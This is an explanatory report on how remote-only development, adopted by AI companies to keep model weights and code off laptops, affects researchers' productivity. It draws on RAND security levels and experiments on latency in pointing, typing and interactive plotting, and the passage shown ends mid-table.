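# Productivity costs of remote-only development for machine learning researchers

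## What remote-only development is and why AI companies consider it

Under remote-only development, researchers work on code, data and model weights only on company servers and never store them on their own devices. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The researcher's laptop only displays what is happening on the server and sends back what the researcher types. "Remote" refers to the server, so the rule applies to researchers in the company's office as well as those at home.

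AI companies consider remote-only development because it keeps models and code off laptops, so a thief who steals a laptop gets neither. A hacker who breaks into the laptop also finds less to take, but one who controls it can still watch the session. The drawbacks fall mostly on researchers, whose typing, plotting and debugging may slow down and whose work may stop when the network goes down. How noticeable these problems are depends on the technical setup, of which three are common.

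### Three ways to work on a distant machine

In pixel streaming, the whole desktop runs on the server and the laptop receives pictures of it. When the researcher presses the letter *a*, software on the laptop sends the key press over the network to the code editor on the server, which adds the letter and redraws its window. The server then compresses the changed part of the screen and sends it back as an image or a video frame, which the laptop decodes and displays. Input latency is the time from key press to visible response. Here it includes at least one round-trip time, which is the time a message takes to reach the server and return, plus the time to compress and decode the picture. Scrolling through a file or rotating a plot has the same delay. A thin client is a device that only displays such a screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements.

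When the connection drops, the picture freezes and the researcher cannot even scroll through the open file. Programs on the server usually keep running, so after reconnecting the researcher normally finds the desktop as it was.

A terminal session carries text instead of pictures. The researcher logs in over SSH, an encrypted connection for typing commands on another computer, and edits files in a program such as Vim that runs on the server. Each key press still makes a round trip, because the letter normally appears only after the server sends it back. But the reply is a few bytes long and the laptop draws the characters itself, so a low-capacity connection does less harm. Complaints about terminals tend to be about the tools. In *VS Code Remote Development*, a blog post from the software company Simple Thread, a developer finds Vim over SSH good enough for the odd configuration file but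 misses a familiar set-up and plugins for anything longer. A lost connection stops the typing and can also kill running work, since many programs end when the terminal session that started them ends. Researchers guard against this by submitting long jobs to a scheduler or using a program such as tmux that keeps the session alive on the server.

The third arrangement, the remote editor, splits the work between the two machines. Microsoft's engineers wanted to run their code editor, VS Code, "in two places at once" (Microsoft, *Remote Development with VS Code*, 2019). The window runs on the laptop, while the files, terminal and debugger stay on the server. On connecting, the editor installs a companion program on the server and keeps it up to date (Microsoft, *Remote Development FAQ*). When the researcher opens a file, its text is copied into the laptop's memory, so typing doesn't have to wait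 for the network. Saving the file, searching the project, running code and debugging still need the server. If the connection drops, the researcher can usually keep typing in files that are already open, but cannot save them to the server, open others or run anything.

Remote editors feel the fastest of the remote arrangements, but they are also the hardest to secure. With pixel streaming, a company can block file transfer and the clipboard so that only images reach the laptop. With a remote editor, the text of every open file is in the laptop's memory, and the editor may write recovery copies of unsaved work to the disk. Microsoft's product documentation, *VS Code Remote Development*, states that no source code needs to be on the local machine. This makes remote-only development possible but does not enforce it, because a researcher with ordinary SSH access can copy a file to the laptop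 with one command. A company that uses remote editors and wants the full protection has to add controls against such copies.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion of laptops at AI companies starts from a security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research institute RAND (2024). The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level represents the strongest class of attacker that a system can probably keep out. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures such a system would need. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at the companies that build the most capable models, and offers the benchmarks as a rough guide rather than a compliance standard.

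At SL2, the second-lowest security level, companies keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. RAND treats this as groundwork because a company can monitor and control the weights only once all the copies are on a limited number of known systems. Staff who connect from outside use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted route into the company's network. They also confirm their identity with a hardware key, either at every sensitive interaction or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation.

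*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, whether in code, documents or someone's head. Its levels build on the earlier ones and match the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | RAND on weights | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on code and ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
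| 1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres, though not exclusively | Monitoring software on laptops that hold insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Only on servers, never on laptops; no access over unprotected Wi-Fi | Encrypted disks on laptops that hold local copies; central management with remote wiping |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; no extra copies by researchers | Company devices only; no USB drives; limits on clipboard and screen capture |
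| 4 | Standard operations of leading state hackers | Physically separate machines with a hardware cap on output | Remote work from only approved fixed locations; prior approval for foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use | No remote work; travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site |

Remote-only development is stricter about code than the benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that some laptops at SL2 will hold local clones of sensitive repositories, and they require those laptops' disks to be encrypted. They rule out lasting copies outside designated storage systems only at SL4. A company that bans all local code while aiming for SL2 or SL3 is therefore applying the rule for model weights to material that RAND's researchers would accept on a well-managed laptop.

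From level 4 upwards, the rules also restrict researchers to "approved fixed locations", a small set of static offices that meet physical, network and monitoring requirements. Hotels and co-working desks do not qualify, even where a VPN would work. Level 5 bans work outside secured premises, including by remote access, though researchers inside those premises could still use a thin client. The 20 experts at the 2025 workshop behind these levels disagreed sharply about measures that would greatly reduce productivity, and only one had expertise in AI research. The benchmarks are informed judgements about security, and are of little use for estimating how much the rules would hinder the people working under them.

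In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. Researchers still sometimes had weights on their laptops, according to Thiergart, who expected companies to scale this back. The estimate is informal, and Thiergart co-leads a task force that works to make SL5 possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers from AI labs among the task force's more than 50 participants. The first revision of the resulting standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in May 2026. It calls for security standards that are "productivity-optimised", so the people writing the strictest rules accept that the effect on researchers' productivity matters.

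### Why code and ideas are harder to centralise than weights

The weights of leading models took up terabytes in 2024, according to RAND, and most uses of a model need only its answers. A company can therefore let researchers use the weights without letting them take the weights away. One arrangement RAND proposes for SL3 lets approved researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data each can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years with one account and 20 months with 50 accounts working together. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size, which cuts those times to about eight years for one account and two months for 50.

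The same limit would do little to stop code from leaving. A training system of 50,000 lines takes up perhaps two megabytes, well within one day's share of the allowance. The most valuable part may be much smaller. Thiergart mentions secrets that amount to a couple of lines. Many people also need to read the code to do their work, from researchers trying out improvements to engineers making the model run faster.

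The same idea also tends to exist in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an invented company where a researcher asks a colleague about a new training recipe. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. Remote-only development would prevent the download, but it wouldn't stop employees from reading the recipe in the channel or either of the two from discussing it over dinner at a conference.

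The laptop is still worth securing because employees take it outside the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe burglars in employees' homes, thieves in public places, intelligence services that get into hotel rooms, and border officials who open devices under the guise of a security inspection. Removing the files from the laptop means that none of them can get a stored copy from it, but people nearby can still see the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91 per cent of attempts. Those tests took place on business premises rather than in cafés, but they help to explain why the stricter levels restrict where employees work as well as the files on their laptops.

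### What the rule changes in a working day

Much of machine learning research happens on servers whether or not a company requires remote-only development. A researcher might begin the day by reading the logs of overnight training runs. The runs used the company's GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI, and the logs are stored on the servers too. Because the researcher reads them in a browser or terminal, a ban on local files changes little about this task. The researcher also launches the next run by sending a command to the same servers.

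The rule can affect the work between those two steps. The researcher edits the code, perhaps in a copy on the laptop, and tries it on a tiny example that needs no GPU. Researchers now give some of this work to coding agents, AI systems that edit, run and test code by themselves on a person's instruction. An agent that runs on the server does not have to wait for the laptop's connection. Later the researcher plots the numbers from the run, which are often small enough to download. Many people explore them in a notebook, a document that combines code with the tables and plots it produces. Some bugs, such as a mistake in the code that reads the training data, may show up on a laptop within seconds, but a fault that appears only when hundreds of GPUs work together has to be found where the GPUs are.

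So the cost that matters is the extra cost of forbidding local work. The whole cost of using servers is much larger, and researchers would pay most of it anyway. As a rough sum:

extra cost = (time for each task on the server − time for the same task on the laptop), added up over the tasks that the researcher would otherwise do on the laptop, + working time lost to disconnections and approvals that local work would have avoided

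Suppose a researcher redraws a plot 100 times a day, and each redraw takes one second on the server instead of half a second on the laptop. That adds 50 seconds a day. A two-hour wait for free GPUs adds nothing, because it would be just as long with the code on the laptop. Some tasks may take less time remotely because the server is faster. The total added time could be close to zero for someone who already spends the day in a remote editor, but considerable for someone who does much of the analysis on trains. This sum will underestimate the lost productivity if delay also changes what people try.

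Remote-only development can slow researchers down in four ways. The most constant is delay, which affects every response that has to cross the network. Lost connections cause no trouble on most days but may occasionally take up a whole afternoon. Researchers may also have poorer tools, because RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying the inside of models needs full access to the weights, which the SL3 rules do not allow. Finally, researchers spend time on access and approvals, from repeatedly touching a hardware key to going through the security review that RAND calls for before any sensitive action at SL3. RAND expects that this review may cause significant delay.

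## Experiments on delay in typing and pointing

Delay is the easiest of these problems to reproduce in a laboratory, because experimenters can add a known number of milliseconds to a computer's response and measure how long tasks take. In pointing tasks, a delay of less than a tenth of a second clearly slows people down, and it slows them more when the targets are small. People seem to tolerate more delay when typing, but there is much less evidence for this.

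### Where the delay comes from

A computer takes time to respond even without a network. It checks the mouse at fixed intervals, so it registers each movement slightly late. This wait averages 8.3 milliseconds (ms) for a mouse checked 60 times a second, according to MacKenzie and Ware (1993) in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*. The program then has to compute its response, and the screen has to display it. For *Evaluating the Effects of Network Delay and Jitter on Gameplay Performance*, Cilley, Dong and colleagues (2026) filmed a gaming PC at 240 frames a second and counted the frames between a mouse click and the first change on the screen. The delay averaged about 36 ms, with no network involved.

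Remote work adds further steps. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection of standards from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides response time into the time taken to reach the server, process the request, send back the result and draw it on the user's device. Pixel streaming adds image processing on both the server and the user's device. The three common arrangements differ mainly in how often the researcher must wait for these steps.

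| Part of the delay | Pixel streaming | Terminal session | Remote editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, mouse and screen | As in local work | As in local work | As in local work |
| Network round trip | Every visible response | Nearly every typed letter | Opening and saving files, searching, running code, debugging and often code suggestions |
| Server processing | Every visible response | Nearly every typed letter | The same tasks as for the network |
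| Compressing and decoding pictures | Every visible response | None | None |

The server can add more delay than the network. Wong and Seltzer, in *Operating System Support for Multi-User, Remote, Graphical Interaction*, found that response delays on heavily loaded thin-client servers could be up to 100 times the shortest delay people can perceive. They tested systems from around 2000, but a researcher whose remote desktop shares a machine with a colleague's data-processing job could still have the same problem.

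Distance sets a minimum for the network's share of the delay. In *The Case for VM-based Cloudlets in Mobile Computing*, Satyanarayanan, Bahl and colleagues report average round-trip times from Pittsburgh of 44 ms to Ottawa, 84 ms to Seattle, 116 ms to Dublin and 223 ms to Hong Kong. The measurements are from the 2000s, and today's routes may be faster. But even at the speed of light, a round trip would take 42 ms to Dublin and 86 ms to Hong Kong.

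### Pointing with a mouse

Fitts' law is a formula that predicts how long people take to hit a target from its distance and width. MacKenzie and Ware used this version of it:

difficulty = log₂(distance ÷ width + 1)

movement time = a + b × difficulty

The unit of difficulty is the bit. For a small, distant target, doubling the distance or halving the width adds about one bit. The constant *a* is a fixed time added to every movement, and *b* is the extra time for each bit.

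MacKenzie and Ware expected delay to multiply with difficulty. On one account of pointing, people reach a target through a series of smaller movements, each of which closes part of the remaining gap. After each movement they look at the screen to see where the pointer has got to. A harder target takes more of these movements, and the person sits through the delay every time. That gives a longer formula, in which *c* sets the weight of the delay:

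movement time = a + (b + c × lag) × difficulty

In the experiment, eight volunteers who were used to a mouse moved a pointer to a vertical strip on the screen and clicked. The strips were 6 to 48 pixels wide and 96 to 384 pixels away, which gave difficulties from 1.58 to 6.02 bits. Software delayed the mouse's signals to produce four lags. Each volunteer made 1,152 timed attempts over two or three sessions.

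| Lag | Average movement time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 ms | 911 ms | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 934 ms | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1,059 ms | 4.9% |
| 225 ms | 1,493 ms | 11.3% |

At 75 ms of lag, people were 16 per cent slower than at the shortest lag, and at 225 ms they were 64 per cent slower. About 217 ms of extra lag added 582 ms per target. The error rate also tripled, and in real work somebody who misses a button has to click again, so the movement times understate the time lost.

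The formula that fitted best, with times in milliseconds, was:

movement time = 230 + (169 + 1.03 × lag) × difficulty

A formula that multiplies lag by the difficulty of the target accounted for 93.5 per cent of the variation in movement times. A simpler formula, in which lag adds the same time to every target, accounted for 89.8 per cent. The difference in fit is modest, but the volunteers lost more time to lag on the harder targets, as the multiplying formula predicts.

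If a researcher in Pittsburgh works through pixel streaming and wants to click a button 24 pixels wide and 384 pixels away, the difficulty is log₂(17), or 4.09 bits. With a server in the same city and a round-trip time of 5 ms, the predicted time is 230 + (169 + 1.03 × 5) × 4.09, or about 942 ms. With a server in Dublin and a round-trip time of 116 ms, it is 230 + (169 + 1.03 × 116) × 4.09, or about 1,410 ms, nearly half a second longer per click. The difference would be 0.69 seconds for the hardest target in the experiment and 0.18 seconds for the easiest.

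A researcher who made 1,000 clicks of the middle kind in a day would lose almost eight minutes by using the server in Dublin. Using the server in the same city would add about 20 seconds a day compared with no lag. Neither figure includes the time needed to compress pictures.

The example probably overstates how much delay slows an ordinary click. MacKenzie and Ware delayed the pointer itself, but many remote desktop programs draw the pointer on the laptop, so it moves immediately and only the button's response is delayed. Dragging a window edge, selecting text or scrolling to a particular line is closer to the experiment, because the researcher has to watch something that the server draws.

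Other pointing experiments broadly support the multiplying effect, but the formula has limits. In *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, Ware and Balakrishnan had people reach for objects in a three-dimensional display. They found that the effect of lag in tracking the hand again multiplied with the difficulty of the task, while lag in tracking the head mattered little. Watson, Walker and colleagues (1998) note in *Effects of Variation in System Responsiveness on User Performance in Virtual Environments* that the formula fitted these three-dimensional tasks less well when they were very difficult. They also describe an experiment with two participants in which Fitts' law no longer held at lags above 250 ms, so the formula is not a reliable guide for a satellite link with a delay of 600 ms.

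### How a whole program responds through a thin client

People who work through a thin client use menus, brushes, dialogue boxes and much else besides buttons. Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan (2006), in *Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients*, measured how long programs took to respond as the network got worse. In one test they used the photo editor GIMP through VNC, a program for pixel streaming. They kept the connection's capacity at 100 megabits a second, which is ample, and changed only the round-trip time. At each setting they timed 3,318 responses and sorted them into five bands, from crisp to unusable. Satyanarayanan and colleagues reprint the counts:

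| Round-trip time | Crisp (under 150 ms) | Noticeable to annoying (150 ms to 1 s) | Annoying (1 to 2 s) | Unacceptable (2 to 5 s) | Unusable (over 5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 3,278 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 ms | 3,214 | 82 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 66 ms | 2,710 | 572 | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 ms | 2,296 | 973 | 20 | 6 | 23 |

At 20 ms, 97 per cent of responses were still crisp, compared with 69 per cent at 100 ms, although only 49 responses at 100 ms took longer than a second. Satyanarayanan and colleagues, who were arguing for putting servers close to users, conclude that photo editing suffers "unacceptably" at 100 ms. Most of the timings don't support so strong a word. Still, users are likely to notice when nearly a third of responses are sluggish.

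The bands come from older usability guidelines, so a response counted as annoying if it took long enough, whether or not a user had complained. The bands are also coarse. A delay of 75 ms falls well within the crisp band, yet it slowed MacKenzie and Ware's volunteers by 16 per cent. Responses of 200 ms and 900 ms fall in the same band, although a programmer would hardly consider them alike.

Tolia and colleagues found that latency was a bigger problem than bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Latency did the most harm in tightly coupled tasks such as photo editing, where the user has to see the result of one action before taking the next. Reading web pages is not tightly coupled. Programming involves both sorts of task. A researcher stepping through code in a debugger needs each result before deciding what to do next, but one reading a long file can tolerate an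 occasional pause.

*On the performance of wide-area thin-client computing* (2006) compared six popular thin-client platforms across the United States and reached a similar conclusion. Latency was often the main limit on performance, and techniques that saved bandwidth often made performance worse. If a remote desktop is already getting enough data, buying staff faster internet connections may do little to improve it, and moving the server closer would help more.

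### Typing

Experiments on how delays in displaying typed letters affect typing are hard to find. MacKenzie and Ware mention text entry as a task with negligible lag, meaning that word processors respond quickly. They did not test typing with slow responses, so their remark is not evidence that people can type comfortably through a distant server.

The closest recent evidence is a by-product of research on touchscreens. *KeySense* (2026) describes a keyboard that lets people type with all ten fingers on an ordinary touchscreen and uses a language model on a remote server to work out which words they meant. Results came back after about 110 ms, including about 56 ms of communication with the server. No participant reported a lag when the system suggested or confirmed words. But the experiment did not compare shorter and longer delays, and the participants were busy learning an unfamiliar keyboard.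 Because they were waiting for words to be recognised, the result is a better guide to delays in code suggestions in a remote editor than to delays in displaying typed letters in a terminal.

Typing probably tolerates delay better than pointing does. Watson and colleagues distinguish open-loop tasks, such as throwing a ball, in which people act without feedback, from closed-loop tasks, such as driving, in which they keep correcting what they do. A practised typist who knows what comes next is working largely open-loop. *KeySense* cites an average of 82.6 words a minute for a group of expert typists, or about one letter every 145 ms at five letters a word. With the server in Dublin, each letter would usually appear before the typist pressed the next key. With the server in Hong Kong, the screen would be one or two letters behind, but a typist in the middle of a familiar phrase might not mind.

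Delay affects corrections more than ordinary typing, because someone holding down the backspace key has to watch the screen to know when to stop. If the key repeats 30 times a second, a delay of 150 ms means that four or five more letters are deleted before the screen catches up. Moving through a line with the arrow keys has the same problem. Programmers do a lot of both, since much of their typing is small changes to existing code, so a test of copying prose would probably underestimate how much delay affects them.

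Remote desktops can also disrupt the timing of key presses. Kuzminykh, Ghita and Silonosov (2020), in *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern*, tested whether a server could recognise users by their typing over Microsoft's remote desktop system. The system sends key presses without timestamps and does not prioritise them over other data in the session. When other traffic competed for the connection, the gaps between key presses on the server changed substantially. Because the study was testing a security check, it reports no typing speeds or error rates. Its results suggest that a researcher who types while a large picture is updating may see letters arrive in bursts.

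Some of the delay can be deliberate. Kuzminykh and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to hold key presses briefly and send several together, which saved up to 78 per cent of bandwidth while keeping the average response below 150 ms. The added delay is not worthwhile for a researcher on an office network, who has bandwidth to spare.

Remote editors should avoid most of these problems, since typing in them doesn't wait for the network, but there seem to be no published tests of how fast people type in them. Software that predicts what the server will show can give terminals some of the same benefit.

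### When the delay keeps changing

The delays so far have been constant, but delay on real connections varies, and this variation (jitter) may bother people more than a longer constant delay. Cilley and colleagues tested this by having 25 students play 30-second rounds of a simple shooting game, with every combination of five added delays, from 0 to 100 ms, and five lengths of interruption, from 0 to 120 ms. The interruptions made the picture stutter, as it does when frames arrive late. The students rated each round from 1 to 5.

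Neither the delay nor the stutter significantly changed how many enemies the players hit or how accurately they shot, but both lowered the average rating. An added delay of 100 ms with no stutter lowered it only from 4.44 to 4.12, while stutters of 120 ms with no added delay lowered it to 2.82. By interpolating between the ratings, Cilley and colleagues estimated that 100 ms of steady delay was about as unpleasant as 30 to 35 ms of jitter.

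The stable scores seem to contradict MacKenzie and Ware, who saw a clear effect at 75 ms. The game may explain some of the difference. Only one enemy was alive at a time and it always walked towards the player, so aiming may have been fairly easy, and Fitts' law predicts the smallest loss for easy targets. The scores were also a coarse measure, since a typical player killed about six enemies in a round. With 25 players, a loss of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

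Other game experiments have found larger effects. In 2015, David Finkel and the students' supervisor, Mark Claypool, found that players' performance and ratings fell by about 25 per cent for every 100 ms of added latency. In a 2025 experiment at the same institute, 31 players' ratings dropped most sharply between 0 and 50 ms of latency and between 0 and 30 ms of jitter. So the 2026 result is good evidence that stutter is unpleasant, but it only weakly supports the idea that a steady 100 ms of latency does no harm.

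Watson and colleagues also found that variation in response time affected performance only when its standard deviation was above 82 ms. In three experiments with 10 to 12 participants each, people wearing 1990s virtual-reality headsets grasped a moving box and put it down on a pedestal. Poor responsiveness affected placing the box more than grasping it, because people had to keep checking and correcting its position. Programmers do a similar task when they drag the end of a text selection to the right character.

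Software can smooth out jitter by holding each picture for a moment before showing it, but this delays every response. Cilley and colleagues cite a game-streaming test in which such a buffer greatly reduced visible stutter but added up to 166 ms of latency. By MacKenzie and Ware's formula, that much lag would add about 0.7 seconds to the time the researcher takes to click the 24-pixel button. A buffer that size might suit watching a recorded experiment but would be a bad choice for editing code.

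### From short tasks to a day of programming

The limits of hand and eye measured in these experiments should be much the same for AI researchers as for student volunteers, but the experiments don't show how often researchers reach those limits in their work. MacKenzie and Ware's volunteers did nothing but hit targets, whereas a programmer may spend several minutes reading a function before changing one line. Among such pauses, a delay of 100 ms could make no noticeable difference, or it could break the programmer's concentration at the wrong moment and lose them far more than 100 ms. None of the experiments used a programming task, so they don't show which is more common.

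People also adapt to lag. MacKenzie and Ware note that users can move, wait for the screen and move again, which prevents errors but takes longer. Over several weeks a programmer might learn keyboard shortcuts that replace most pointing, which would make the laboratory figures too high. Programmers might also give up small tidying edits because each has become a nuisance, and then the figures would be too low. A researcher who leaves much of the editing to a coding agent on the server will press fewer keys, though reading and correcting the agent's work still involves scrolling and selecting text.

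The participants also had to play the stuttering round to the end, while a researcher with a stuttering remote desktop may be able to copy the file to a laptop and carry on there. The ratings may be a better guide than the scores to how tempting that is, because Cilley and colleagues' players did about as well with the stutter as without it but still disliked it. A company that looked only at how much work its researchers finished could miss irritation that leads to a workaround.

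## Experiments on delay in plotting and data exploration

Delay can also reduce what people achieve without irritating them. People exploring data with a plot that responds slowly can discover less, and some don't notice the delay.

Researchers explore an interactive plot by zooming in, selecting points or moving the mouse over a line, and the result of each action often determines the next. Someone looking at a loss curve, which plots a model's error against training steps, might zoom in on a spike, see that it lasts 200 steps, and then hover over the line to read the exact values. The second step depends on the result of the first, so the researcher has to wait for each in turn. A half-second delay on each of ten actions adds only five seconds, but the delay may also lead people to explore the data less.

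### Half a second added to each action

Liu and Heer, in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, tested how delay affects data exploration with 16 people who had analysed data in programs such as Excel, R and Tableau. Each person spent up to 30 minutes exploring each of two datasets: 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing service and 140 million records of American domestic flights. Four or five linked plots showed each dataset. Pointing at one airline in a bar chart, for example, updated the other plots to show only that airline's flights, a technique called brushing.

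The program ran at its normal speed for one dataset. For the other, Liu and Heer added 500 ms to each of the four main operations. Half the participants had the slow session first. Liu and Heer did not tell participants about the added delay until the end.

| Operation | Normal session | Slow session |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing | 20 ms | 520 ms |
| Selecting | 20 ms | 520 ms |
| Panning | 100 ms | 600 ms |
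| Zooming | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms |

Liu and Heer had first tried adding a full second, but the people in that pilot found the program unusable, especially for brushing.

Participants said aloud whatever they found interesting, and Liu and Heer sorted the remarks into types. An observation was read from a single state of the display, such as a bump in check-ins after lunch. A generalisation drew on several states, and a hypothesis was a guess about the data, often an explanation. Participants made fewer of all three per minute in the slow sessions. They also moved the mouse less, brushed less and covered less of the dataset, loading fewer distinct blocks of data. Boredom doesn't seem to explain this, because they stayed about as long and voiced questions at a similar rate.

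The delay affected brushing most. At 20 ms the linked plots change so smoothly that one participant compared them to "a nice movie", while at 520 ms the viewer has to remember one picture until the next appears. Zooming already took a second, so the extra delay lengthened it by only half, and people did not zoom significantly less. The drop in remarks was also concentrated in those that drew on several plots, and Liu and Heer found no significant drop in those based on a single plot.

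Designers often aim for responses within 100 ms. *Mosaic Selections* (Heer, Moritz and Pechuk, 2025) repeats that target and adds that people may tolerate a one-second wait for a new chart, but that the same wait can make panning and zooming unusable. The claim about zooming is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which zooming took a second even in the normal sessions. There is stronger evidence that brushing needs a fast response.

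Liu and Heer counted participants' remarks but did not score them for quality or check whether they were true. They also tested 28 measures, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. To keep the slow version usable, the program skipped some brushing actions when they came too quickly, so participants were bound to see fewer updates. But participants also attempted less brushing, which the skipping doesn't directly explain.

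#### Effects that outlast the delay

Liu and Heer also report that people who had the delay in their first session still made fewer observations and generalisations in the next one, after the delay was removed. If that holds for AI researchers, a morning on a bad hotel connection could make them less curious in the office that afternoon. Liu and Heer point to a similar pattern in Google searches, where an extra 300 ms of delay led people to search less, and the drop lasted for days after the normal speed returned.

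The plotting experiment is weak evidence of carry-over, though. Each participant had one slow session and one normal session, so the test compares the eight people who had the slow session first with the eight who had it second. If the first eight were just less talkative, the result would look the same. The logs of what people did in the program showed no significant carry-over.

Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed between the sessions. When Liu and Heer explained the purpose of the study, 15 of the 16 said the delay had not influenced how they worked. A company that asks its researchers whether remote plotting slows them down may therefore get an over-optimistic answer. People who don't notice a delay also have little reason to copy the data to a laptop to escape it, so a delay can cause researchers to miss findings without creating pressure for workarounds.

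### Longer waits and rough first answers

If the server needs several seconds to compute a plot, it can show a rough version first. *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this helps. In the study, 24 students explored three datasets for up to 12 minutes each, with a different kind of plot for each dataset. Instant plots appeared after about 130 ms. Blocking plots showed a loading animation for 6 or 12 seconds and then the full result. Progressive plots took just as long to finish, but almost immediately showed an estimate with error margins, based on a tenth of the data, and refined it in steps.

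| Average per minute | Instant | Progressive | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights spoken aloud | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of possible plots viewed | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
| Brushing actions | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 |

Students with blocking plots reported 28 per cent fewer insights per minute than those with instant plots. With progressive plots they reported 8 per cent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 24 people took part, so a small real loss remains possible. However, students did less than half as much brushing with progressive plots as with instant ones.

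These delays were at least 12 times as long as Liu and Heer's, yet people still found nearly three quarters as much as they did with instant plots. One reason may be that they used the wait to think. A student said the wait gave time to think but might also stop people from stumbling on something unexpected, because they would already have an idea in mind. The explanation fits older experiments that Liu and Heer describe, in which people planned more and solved sliding-tile puzzles in fewer moves when each move was more laborious. But those puzzles had a known goal, and planning may help less when a researcher doesn't yet know what is wrong with a training run.

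Progressive plots help with slow computation but not with a slow network, because even the rough version has to cross the network before the researcher sees it. They would suit a researcher summarising billions of numbers on a nearby server, but would do little for one hovering over a small plot on a server on another continent.

### Searches in which delay hardly mattered

Battle, Crouser and colleagues found much weaker effects in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*. They asked paid online participants to find a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, nearly all of them birds. Participants saw about 1 per cent of the grid at a time and dragged it to see the rest. They did not know that it contained two dinosaurs. Pictures on the way to one dinosaur appeared at once, while those on the way to the other took up to 14 seconds to appear, depending on the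 group. The researchers recorded which dinosaur each participant found first.

With no hint about where to look, people found the quick dinosaur first about as often whatever the delay. When they were told that the target was in the left half, there was still no significant difference. Delay did matter in a third version, in which participants knew that the target lay either straight to the left or straight to the right. With no delay, 10 of 21 people found the nominally quick dinosaur first, compared with 19 of 20 when the maximum delay was 14 seconds. Battle and colleagues then repeated this version with delays spread evenly between 0 and 14 seconds. The effect was weaker and more gradual, and was not significant at the usual threshold.

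They conclude that delay matters more in simpler tasks. This is consistent with earlier research on computer response times, which found that people tolerate longer waits when doing complicated work such as computer-aided design. But the experiment measured which route people took, not how long the search lasted or how much they learned. Someone with no idea where the dinosaur was could hardly have known which direction would be slow. People could also keep moving while the pictures loaded. The pilots found no effect at 500 ms, but that doesn't contradict Liu and Heer, because dragging a grid of birds is closer to panning a map than to brushing linked plots.

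### Keeping earlier results on the screen

If a plot has to be slow, a different layout can recover some of the time. In *Facilitating Exploration with Interaction Snapshots under High Latency*, Wu, Chang and colleagues gave online participants a chart of a company's sales and asked whether any month had passed 80 units. Participants had to request each month separately, and each loaded slowly. With a chart that showed one month at a time, the median participant took 37 seconds. A second version let participants request several months at once but displayed each result in the same place. Its median was 33 seconds, which was not significantly faster. When the results stayed on the screen side by side, the median fell to 17 seconds. Accuracy was similar in all three versions.

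The second version didn't help because people didn't take advantage of it. *Making Sense of Asynchrony in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same work, reports that participants waited for each answer before making the next request. Otherwise, a chart for March might appear just after they had asked for May. A larger experiment with 450 people then compared the ordinary layout with one that kept up to four recent results side by side. Participants looked through a year of share prices to find a month above a threshold, the highest month or the overall trend. The table gives median times in seconds.

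| Layout and random delay per request | Threshold | Highest month | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no delay | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| Ordinary, 0 to 1 second | 19 | 30 | 20 |
| Ordinary, 0 to 5 seconds | 45 | 60 | 44 |
| Side by side, no delay | 14 | 27 | 15 |
| Side by side, 0 to 1 second | 16 | 29 | 21 |
| Side by side, 0 to 5 seconds | 26 | 39 | 30 |

With the longest delays, the side-by-side layout removed about half of the slowdown. With delays of up to a second it brought no significant improvement, and with no delay it made people slower. It therefore helps more with slow database queries than with ordinary network delay.

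With the ordinary layout, the delays also slowed people by more than the time needed to load each month once. Delays between 0 and 1 second average half a second, so viewing each of the 12 months once should add about 6 seconds, but the median times rose by 9 to 13 seconds. People may have gone back to months they had forgotten, since some complained that they had trouble remembering what they had just seen. The rough estimate of the extra cost of remote-only development would miss this additional time because it only adds up the waits for a fixed list of tasks.

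Side-by-side results help most when people know what they want to ask. In a small follow-up, six students explored data on American wildfires with delays of 5 to 7 seconds. They requested several results at once when they had a definite comparison in mind, but waited for each result when they were looking for ideas, because they needed it to think of the next question. The students found the delay only slightly frustrating, but their sessions lasted less than half an hour and they knew they were trying out a new design.

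### Three ways to show a remote plot

AI researchers could experience these delays often or hardly at all, depending on how a plot gets from the server to the laptop. The server can draw the plot and send it as a single image, as notebooks commonly do. It can instead send the data to the browser, which draws the plot and responds to the mouse on the laptop. Or the researcher can run a plotting program on a remote desktop and view it through pixel streaming.

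| | Static image | Browser plot that computes locally | Streamed desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
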